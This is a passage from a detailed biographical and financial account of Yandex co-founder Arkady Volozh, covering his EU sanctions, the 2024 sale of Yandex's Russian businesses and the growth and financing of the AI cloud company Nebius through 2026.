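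Volozh resigned the same day as chief executive and executive director of Yandex N.V., and from his posts at its international subsidiaries. He called the sanctions decision "misguided and ultimately counterproductive". According to Yandex (2022), his family trust held 45.3% of the votes but only 8.6% of the economic interest, because all its shares were Class B, with ten votes each. In a company with 1,000 shares, 100 of them Class B, the Class B shares would carry 1,000 votes and the other 900 shares would carry 900. A trust with 86 of the Class B shares would own 8.6% of the company and cast 860 of the 1,900 votes, or 45.3%.

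These proportions must be close to the real ones. Although Volozh's economic stake had shrunk since early 2012, his share of the votes had doubled because other early investors had converted their Class B shares to sell them.

EU asset freezes can extend to companies that a sanctioned person owns or controls. Yandex insisted that Volozh was not a controlling shareholder and that the sanctions did not apply to the company. To strengthen this position, Volozh promised not to instruct the trustee while the sanctions lasted. The trust would instead vote as the board recommended, giving the directors close to half the votes at any shareholders' meeting.

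Three days later the board called the listing "wholly unjust" and promised to support his appeal. It said Volozh deserved praise for building "one of the most independent, modern and progressive companies in Russia" (Yandex, 2022). The directors did not answer the specific claims about search results or the foundation.

Normanton, a business journalist, made a fuller case. He wrote that the listing had perplexed many people in business because Volozh was neither a Kremlin crony nor a supporter of the invasion. In 2019 Yandex had reportedly refused to give the FSB, Russia's security service, the encryption keys to its email. Margarita Simonyan, head of the state broadcaster RT, had once called Yandex "worse than Google" for promoting anti-government content. Normanton also mentioned that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and the former American ambassador Michael McFaul had questioned Volozh's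 inclusion on a list of oligarchs. That was an earlier list by the Trump administration, so their comments are not evidence against the EU's reasons.

The revenue ground is the hardest to dispute, since Volozh ran Russia's largest internet company and the ground applies whether or not he supported the war. The point about state banks is weak if foreigners owned four-fifths of the company. The vetoes were real, but the government controlled them only to the extent that the foundation's members would have done as it wished. Yandex removed independent media from its search results, though the Council cited no examples in Volozh's entry and did not mention Yandex News, where the evidence of political selection is much stronger. The Council also named no decision that Volozh himself had taken, so the case against him rested on his position at the top of Yandex.

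### Emigration and the war

Volozh had been based in Tel Aviv since 2014, when he handed over day-to-day management of the Russian business, and he stayed in Israel after the invasion.

Volozh said goodbye to Yandex's staff on 30 December 2022. In a message quoted by Novaya Gazeta Europe, he wrote, "I haven't managed the Russian [branch of] Yandex for a long time now." He called the plan to restructure the company wise and necessary, and offered to advise four start-ups that could develop abroad. He thanked the people who had built "the best tech company in the country" but did not mention the war, and critics took his silence for acquiescence. Marin dates Volozh's resignation to this message, but Volozh had given up his posts in June.

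In early August 2023, journalists noticed that Volozh's personal website described him as a "Kazakhstan-born, Israeli tech entrepreneur". The biography called Yandex one of Europe's largest internet companies without mentioning its Russian origins, according to Meduza's *Yandex co-founder Arkady Volozh updates his entrepreneurial bio* (2023). Many Russians found this evasive. Within days he sent a statement to The Bell: "Russia's invasion of Ukraine is barbaric, and I am categorically against it." He accepted that he shared responsibility for his country's actions.

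Volozh made the statement nearly 18 months after the invasion, and he expected people to ask why he had waited. He wrote that there had been "reasons to stay silent during this long process" and explained that he had spent the time helping Russian engineers who wanted to emigrate. This explanation for his silence is plausible, because speaking out could have endangered employees still in Russia and the negotiations over the company's future. But it was also convenient, because his lawyers asked the EU to lift the sanctions a few days after the statement, as Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) reported from the Financial Times.

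Vladimir Putin attributed Volozh's statement to a wish to save his business, and wished him good health and a good life in Israel. Marin suggests almost the opposite, that Volozh may have spoken because he no longer expected to get anything for his stake. He also estimates that the criticism could have cost Volozh more than $150 million, since his expected payment reportedly fell from $250 million to $70–80 million. That estimate is uncertain, because the buyers were demanding a steep discount on the whole company anyway. There is better evidence that the statement hurt the licensing talks. Mironenko writes that the Dutch parent had expected a broad licence to use Yandex's cloud and self-driving technology, but that after the statement the talks turned to temporary licences. So although Volozh had a motive to speak, he also risked losing technology on which he meant to build his next company.

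### The delisting and the end of his Russian citizenship

His request raised the wider question of whether the EU should take members of the Russian elite off its sanctions list if they denounced the war. This had worked only for Oleg Tinkov, the founder of a Russian bank, whom Britain removed from its own list. A person close to Volozh told the Financial Times that hundreds of sanctioned businessmen were watching.

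The EU at first kept Volozh on its sanctions list. In September 2023 a Bloomberg source expected him to remain there for "another six months at least", according to The Moscow Times' *Tech Billionaire Volozh to Remain Under EU Sanctions* (2023). The EU removed him on 13 March 2024, along with Sergei Mndoyants, a former vice-president of the Russian conglomerate AFK Sistema, and Jozef Hambalek, who led the European branch of a pro-Kremlin motorcycle club.

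The planned sale of Yandex's Russian businesses probably influenced the EU's decision more than the statement did. Yandex announced the agreement in February 2024, a month before the delisting. According to The Moscow Times' *EU Lifts Sanctions on Yandex Co-Founder Volozh* (2024), Reuters' sources said at the time that the legal case against Volozh was weakening because he planned to cut his ties with the Russian company. On that reasoning, the EU could lift the sanctions because his circumstances had changed, without conceding that it had been wrong in 2022.

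No court is known to have ruled on the matter. Yandex announced in June 2022 that he would challenge the listing, but Interfax's *Yandex co-founder Volozh to appeal EU sanction against him* (2022) found no case on file at the EU's court that week. He probably filed one later, since the sources mention arguments in court.

In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that Volozh had renounced his Russian citizenship and had just received confirmation that it had ended. Osipov, summarizing the story for the investment site Oninvest, attributes it to a single source close to Volozh and says Nebius declined to comment. By August The Moscow Times was stating the renunciation as fact, in the headline of *Отказавшийся от российского паспорта основатель «Яндекса» собрал $20 млрд инвестиций* (2026), which calls him the Yandex founder who gave up his Russian passport. The report is probably true, but neither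 Volozh nor his company has publicly confirmed it. He holds an Israeli passport, and the EU's 2022 decision also recorded him as a citizen of Malta.

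## The sale of Yandex and the building of Nebius, 2022 to 2026

Yandex could sell its Russian businesses because in 2007 it had put them under a Dutch holding company, Yandex N.V. The holding company could sell them and continue with the same foreign shareholders and a Nasdaq listing. Esther Dyson, a former director of both Yandex and Nebius, told The Moscow Times that the structure had already helped the company resist the Kremlin. Yandex also had to answer to a foreign regulator, she said, so "there were certain things that we as a company could not do".

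### The price and the buyers

The negotiations took more than a year. Because of the Public Interest Foundation's vetoes, no sale could go ahead against the Kremlin's wishes. Mironenko reports that Sergei Kiriyenko, a senior official in the presidential administration, oversaw the search for buyers.

In February 2024 the two sides agreed on 475 billion roubles for businesses that produced about 95% of Yandex's revenue. Russia required sellers from countries it called "unfriendly", including the Netherlands, to sell for no more than half of market value. Mironenko put the whole company's stock market value at just over a trillion roubles, so the price was a little under half of that.

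The buyers paid partly in cash and partly in Yandex N.V.'s Class A shares, which still traded in Moscow after Nasdaq suspended them in 2022. By the time the sale closed in July 2024, Yandex N.V. had received about $2.8 billion in cash, paid in Chinese yuan, and 162.5 million shares. Reports give the total as both $5.2 billion and $5.4 billion because the rouble rose between February and July. The price of 475 billion roubles was worth $5.2 billion at February's rate of roughly 91 to the dollar and $5.4 billion at July's rate of 88.

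| Buyer | Share of the Russian business |
|---|---|
| Fund for up to 50 of Yandex's Russian managers | 35% |
| Alexander Chachava, a technology investor | 25% |
| A subsidiary of the oil company Lukoil | 15% |
| Pavel Prass, head of a securities depository | 15% |
| Alexander Ryazanov, a former Gazprom executive | 10% |

None of these buyers was under sanctions when the parties announced the deal, and none of the three individual investors had handled a comparable one. They bought through a closed mutual fund, which under Russian law does not have to disclose its beneficiaries, and their promise to keep their stakes covered only one year. Mironenko suggests that Prass may represent the interests of Putin's friend Yury Kovalchuk, having worked with Kovalchuk's companies. The evidence for that connection is circumstantial, but the fund does let the real owners change without outsiders knowing.

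Dyson thought the sellers had done "pretty well", considering that "a lot of companies left with almost nothing". Shareholders gave up most of Yandex at half price but kept a company with a large cash balance and several businesses outside Russia.

### What stayed with the Dutch company

Yandex N.V. kept five main assets:

- **The Mäntsälä data centre**, about an hour's drive north of Helsinki.
- **Nebius**, a cloud computing business that had grown out of Yandex Cloud.
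- **Toloka**, which pays large numbers of people online to prepare and check data for AI systems.
- **Avride**, which develops driverless cars and delivery robots.
- **TripleTen**, an online school that retrains people for jobs in technology.

Nebius also kept engineers, and by late 2025 it had more than 1,000, most of them from Yandex, according to Volozh. The group has since reduced its control of Toloka. Nebius (2026) lists Avride and TripleTen as parts of the group but Toloka only as a company in which it owns a stake. The group also owns a stake in ClickHouse, whose database software began at Yandex.

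The technology licences were harder to settle. Once the talks had turned to temporary licences, two people close to them told The Bell that engineers would have to rewrite Yandex's code when the licences expired. One of them expected this to be slow and expensive. Mironenko's account predates the closing, so it is evidence of what the parties were negotiating, not of the final terms. Even with only temporary licences, Nebius would have kept the people best able to write a replacement.

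### Volozh's return

The EU removed Volozh from its sanctions list in March 2024, which allowed him to return as chief executive in July. On his return, he presented the company as a provider of AI infrastructure. The buyers had acquired the Yandex brand, so in August shareholders approved the name Nebius Group. They also elected Volozh as an executive director. The shares resumed trading on Nasdaq on 21 October 2024, after a suspension of more than two and a half years.

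Volozh compares AI infrastructure to "railways in the industrial revolution". Nebius describes its purpose as helping developers and businesses "take charge of their AI future".

The sale also strengthened his position as a shareholder. Yandex N.V. took back roughly half of its Class A shares, while his family trust kept its Class B shares. In the earlier simplified example of a company with 1,000 shares, the trust owned 86 of the 100 Class B shares. If that company takes back 450 of its 900 Class A shares, the trust's economic stake rises from 8.6% to 15.6%, and its share of the votes from 45% to 59%. His promise not to instruct the trustee applied only while he was under sanctions, so he could use those votes again.

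Nebius has since issued new shares, which reduced both percentages. In December 2024 it sold $700 million worth to investors including Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and the venture capital firm Accel.

### How an AI cloud earns money

An AI cloud has to meet almost all of its costs before the first payment of rent. Nebius has to take four steps:

1. It secures a supply of electricity, usually years ahead.
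2. It builds a data centre or leases one from a landlord.
3. It buys GPUs, mostly from Nvidia, and installs them in servers with the cooling and networks they need.
4. It rents the machines to AI developers, either as dedicated capacity under long contracts or in smaller amounts through its cloud platform.

Nebius had contracts for 4 gigawatts of power by the autumn of 2026 and planned to reach 5 by the end of the year, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год* (2026), a report in the Russian trade press. Morningstar's company profile, *Nebius Group NV*, puts the total capacity of the company's data centres at several hundred megawatts, less than a quarter of the contracted power. Announcements in gigawatts are therefore a poor guide to how much computing power a customer can rent today.

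Volozh told shareholders in November 2025 that the only real limit on Nebius's revenue that year was how much capacity it could bring into service, as Oninvest's *Nebius closed a $3 billion deal with Meta* (2025) reported.

According to company figures reported by ServerNews, Nebius's contracts from the third quarter of 2026 were worth more than $25 million a year per megawatt, and the company expected revenue from comparable contracts of one to three years to match its investment in 19 months, down from 22. These figures imply that equipping a megawatt costs roughly $40 million. The real payback takes longer because revenue also has to cover electricity, staff and interest.

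Customers can shorten the wait by paying some of their rent in advance. For a three-year contract worth $75 million, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Prepayment, as a share of the investment | Nebius must find before opening | Rent still to come |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | $75 million |
| 55% | $18 million | $53 million |
| 100% | Nothing | $35 million |

Prepayments on new contracts covered 50–60% of the related investment in the second quarter of 2026 and more than 100% in the third. ServerNews reports that the third-quarter figure covers only agreements that met certain criteria, a limit some other reports omit. Prepayment gives Nebius money earlier without increasing the total a customer pays, so less comes in later, when Nebius still has to run the machines.

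Profit also depends on how long a GPU remains useful. Nebius spreads the cost of its computing equipment over five years, so a $500,000 server adds $100,000 a year to expenses. If customers stopped renting it after four years because newer chips were available, the annual cost would be $125,000. The company expects to break even before tax in the last quarter of 2027, assuming its equipment remains useful for the full five years.

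### Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia

Nebius's largest contracts are with two companies that also build data centres of their own. Some reports quote the sum the customer has committed to pay, while others quote the most it might eventually spend:

| Customer and date | Committed | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, September 2025 | $17.4 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Meta, November 2025 | About $3 billion | About $3 billion |
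| Meta, March 2026 | $12 billion | $27 billion |

The difference explains why The Moscow Times puts the Microsoft contract at nearly $20 billion while Morningstar puts it at $17 billion. The first Meta contract runs for five years, according to Nebius (2025). The additional $15 billion in the second contract depends on how much spare capacity Nebius has for Meta to take, so it is best left out of estimates of assured income.

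In March 2026, Nvidia agreed to invest a further $2 billion in Nebius, in which it has a 9.3% stake. The investment brings Nebius closer to its most important supplier. But Nebius spends much of its money on Nvidia's chips, so some of the investment will return to Nvidia as sales. This makes the investment weaker evidence of Nebius's prospects than the same sum from an investor that sells it nothing. The $2 billion would cover only about 7% of what Nebius plans to spend in 2026.

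### Results in 2026

Nebius's revenue reached $582.3 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 454% on a year earlier, and $980.8 million in the third. *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元* (2026), a brief from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经), attributes $974 million of the third-quarter total to the AI cloud. Avride and TripleTen are now a very small part of the group's sales.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
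|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $146.1 million | $980.8 million |
| Adjusted EBITDA | −$5.2 million | $465.8 million |
| Net loss | $119.6 million | $37.5 million |
| Capital spending | $955.5 million | $7.30 billion |

EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) leaves out the falling value of the GPUs, one of the largest costs in this business, so the loss figures are more informative.

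金融界's *股价跳水！* (2026) ("Share Price Plunges"), a report on a Chinese financial site, notes that Nebius made an operating profit of $50.4 million. It attributes the net loss to financing costs: $112.5 million in interest and a one-off cost of $49.5 million when holders of convertible notes exchanged that debt for shares.

Phillips (2026), in *Nebius Plans to Spend More Than $3 for Every $1 of Revenue*, notes that about $325 million of the quarter's revenue was a one-time amount from a new partner arrangement. That is more than six times the operating profit, so the business would have made an operating loss without the arrangement, unless the arrangement also brought costs almost as large. The remaining $656 million was still about four and a half times the revenue of a year earlier, but only 13% more than in the second quarter.

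Nebius expects 2026 revenue to be at the bottom of its forecast range of $3.0–3.4 billion. Revenue for the first nine months was $1.96 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* (2026), so reaching $3.0 billion would require slightly more than $1 billion in the last quarter. The company forecasts $12–13 billion for 2027, about four times the revenue it expects for 2026.

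Nebius also raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $20–25 billion to about $27 billion. It had spent $15.4 billion by the end of September, so it would have to spend more than $11 billion in the last three months of the year. It plans capital spending of $40–45 billion in 2027.

After the November results, Nebius shares fell from $154.69 to $107.13 in three trading sessions. They had closed at a high of $286.69 on 18 June 2026. Analysts quoted by Barron's were worried about the spending, not about demand. Some of the fall had other causes, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned and other AI shares were also falling.

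By late trading on 3 December the price had recovered to $113.47, according to EconoTimes' *Nebius Shares Gain 11% Thursday as Five-Day Advance Hits 23%* (2026). That was still 60% below the June high.

### Paying for the expansion

Nebius expects $10 billion in customer prepayments in 2026 and $17–20 billion in 2027. The 2027 prepayments would cover 38–50% of that year's planned spending. Management says that prepayments, loans backed by contracts and the company's own cash could pay for 75–85%. Nebius would have to raise the remainder, roughly $6–11 billion, in other ways.

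Nebius took out secured loans in August and October 2026. ServerNews describes its financing as increasingly tied to particular customer contracts and to infrastructure already in operation. Such loans rely more on the customer's credit than on Nebius's. If Microsoft or Meta owes rent for several years, a lender can advance money now and be repaid from the rent as it arrives. Lenders usually charge less for this than for an unsecured loan to a young company that has made large losses.

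Such a loan is risky because the customer owes rent only for computing power it receives. If a data centre opens six months late, the rent starts late too, but interest is still due in the meantime. Nebius could then have to repay one project's lenders with money it needed to build the next.

Selling shares avoids that risk, but it dilutes existing owners more now that the share price has fallen. In November 2025 Nebius announced a programme to sell up to 25 million Class A shares gradually on the market. That many shares would have raised $7.2 billion at the June 2026 high but only $2.8 billion at the price on 3 December. To raise a given sum, the company now has to sell about two and a half times as many shares as at the June high.

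### Late data centres and dependence on two customers

Landlords are behind schedule on some of the buildings Nebius leases, and the later stages of its New Jersey project, which supplies Microsoft, have slipped into the first half of 2027. Nebius says the customer contracts remain in force.

ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки* (2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said delays at AI cloud companies had held down Microsoft's infrastructure spending, and that the company cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion. EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule* (2026) adds that Microsoft is reviewing projects linked to Nebius and two competitors, IREN and Nscale, and dropping some it considers risky. The article does not establish that Microsoft has dropped a Nebius project.

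The brokerage Rosenblatt sees the delay as a temporary setback. *Nebius-Aktie knickt nach Kurssprung ein* (2026), a report on the German site finanzen.net, is more cautious because a clause in the Microsoft contract means the delay is still a risk for investors. Customers often negotiate the right to cancel capacity that arrives too late, so "committed" revenue is firm only if the supplier delivers on time.

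On 2 December 2026, residents of Vineland, New Jersey, filed a class action over generators at the site, creating another possible obstacle. *Federal Lawsuit Over Generators* (Scott, 2026) presents the suit as a threat to the whole $17.4 billion contract. That is premature for a case only days old, but a court order restricting the generators could lengthen the delay.

At the end of September Nebius had $38.7 billion of contracted work still to deliver. The committed parts of the Microsoft and Meta contracts originally came to $32.4 billion, and the whole group had earned only about $2 billion in the first nine months of the year. The two customers must therefore account for roughly three-quarters of the outstanding work. Either customer could seriously damage Nebius by cancelling, or by not renewing once the customer's own data centres are ready.

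Nebius responds that many other customers want the capacity. It says it has signed contracts worth more than $12 billion since the start of July, and customers would have little reason to pay so much in advance if they could easily find GPUs elsewhere. But the backlog grew by only $1.2 billion between June and September. Even with the quarter's revenue added back, that is far less than $12 billion, so many of the new contracts probably came after September or include sums that customers have not firmly committed to pay.

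The company also argues that it sells more than access to chips. Its platform includes tools for preparing data, training models and running them, and a customer that has built its product on those tools has more trouble leaving than one that only rents machines. This is a sensible strategy for a team that came from Yandex, but the large prepayments are better evidence of a GPU shortage than of loyalty to the software. The software will matter more when contracts of one to three years expire and Nebius has to find customers for chips that are no longer new.
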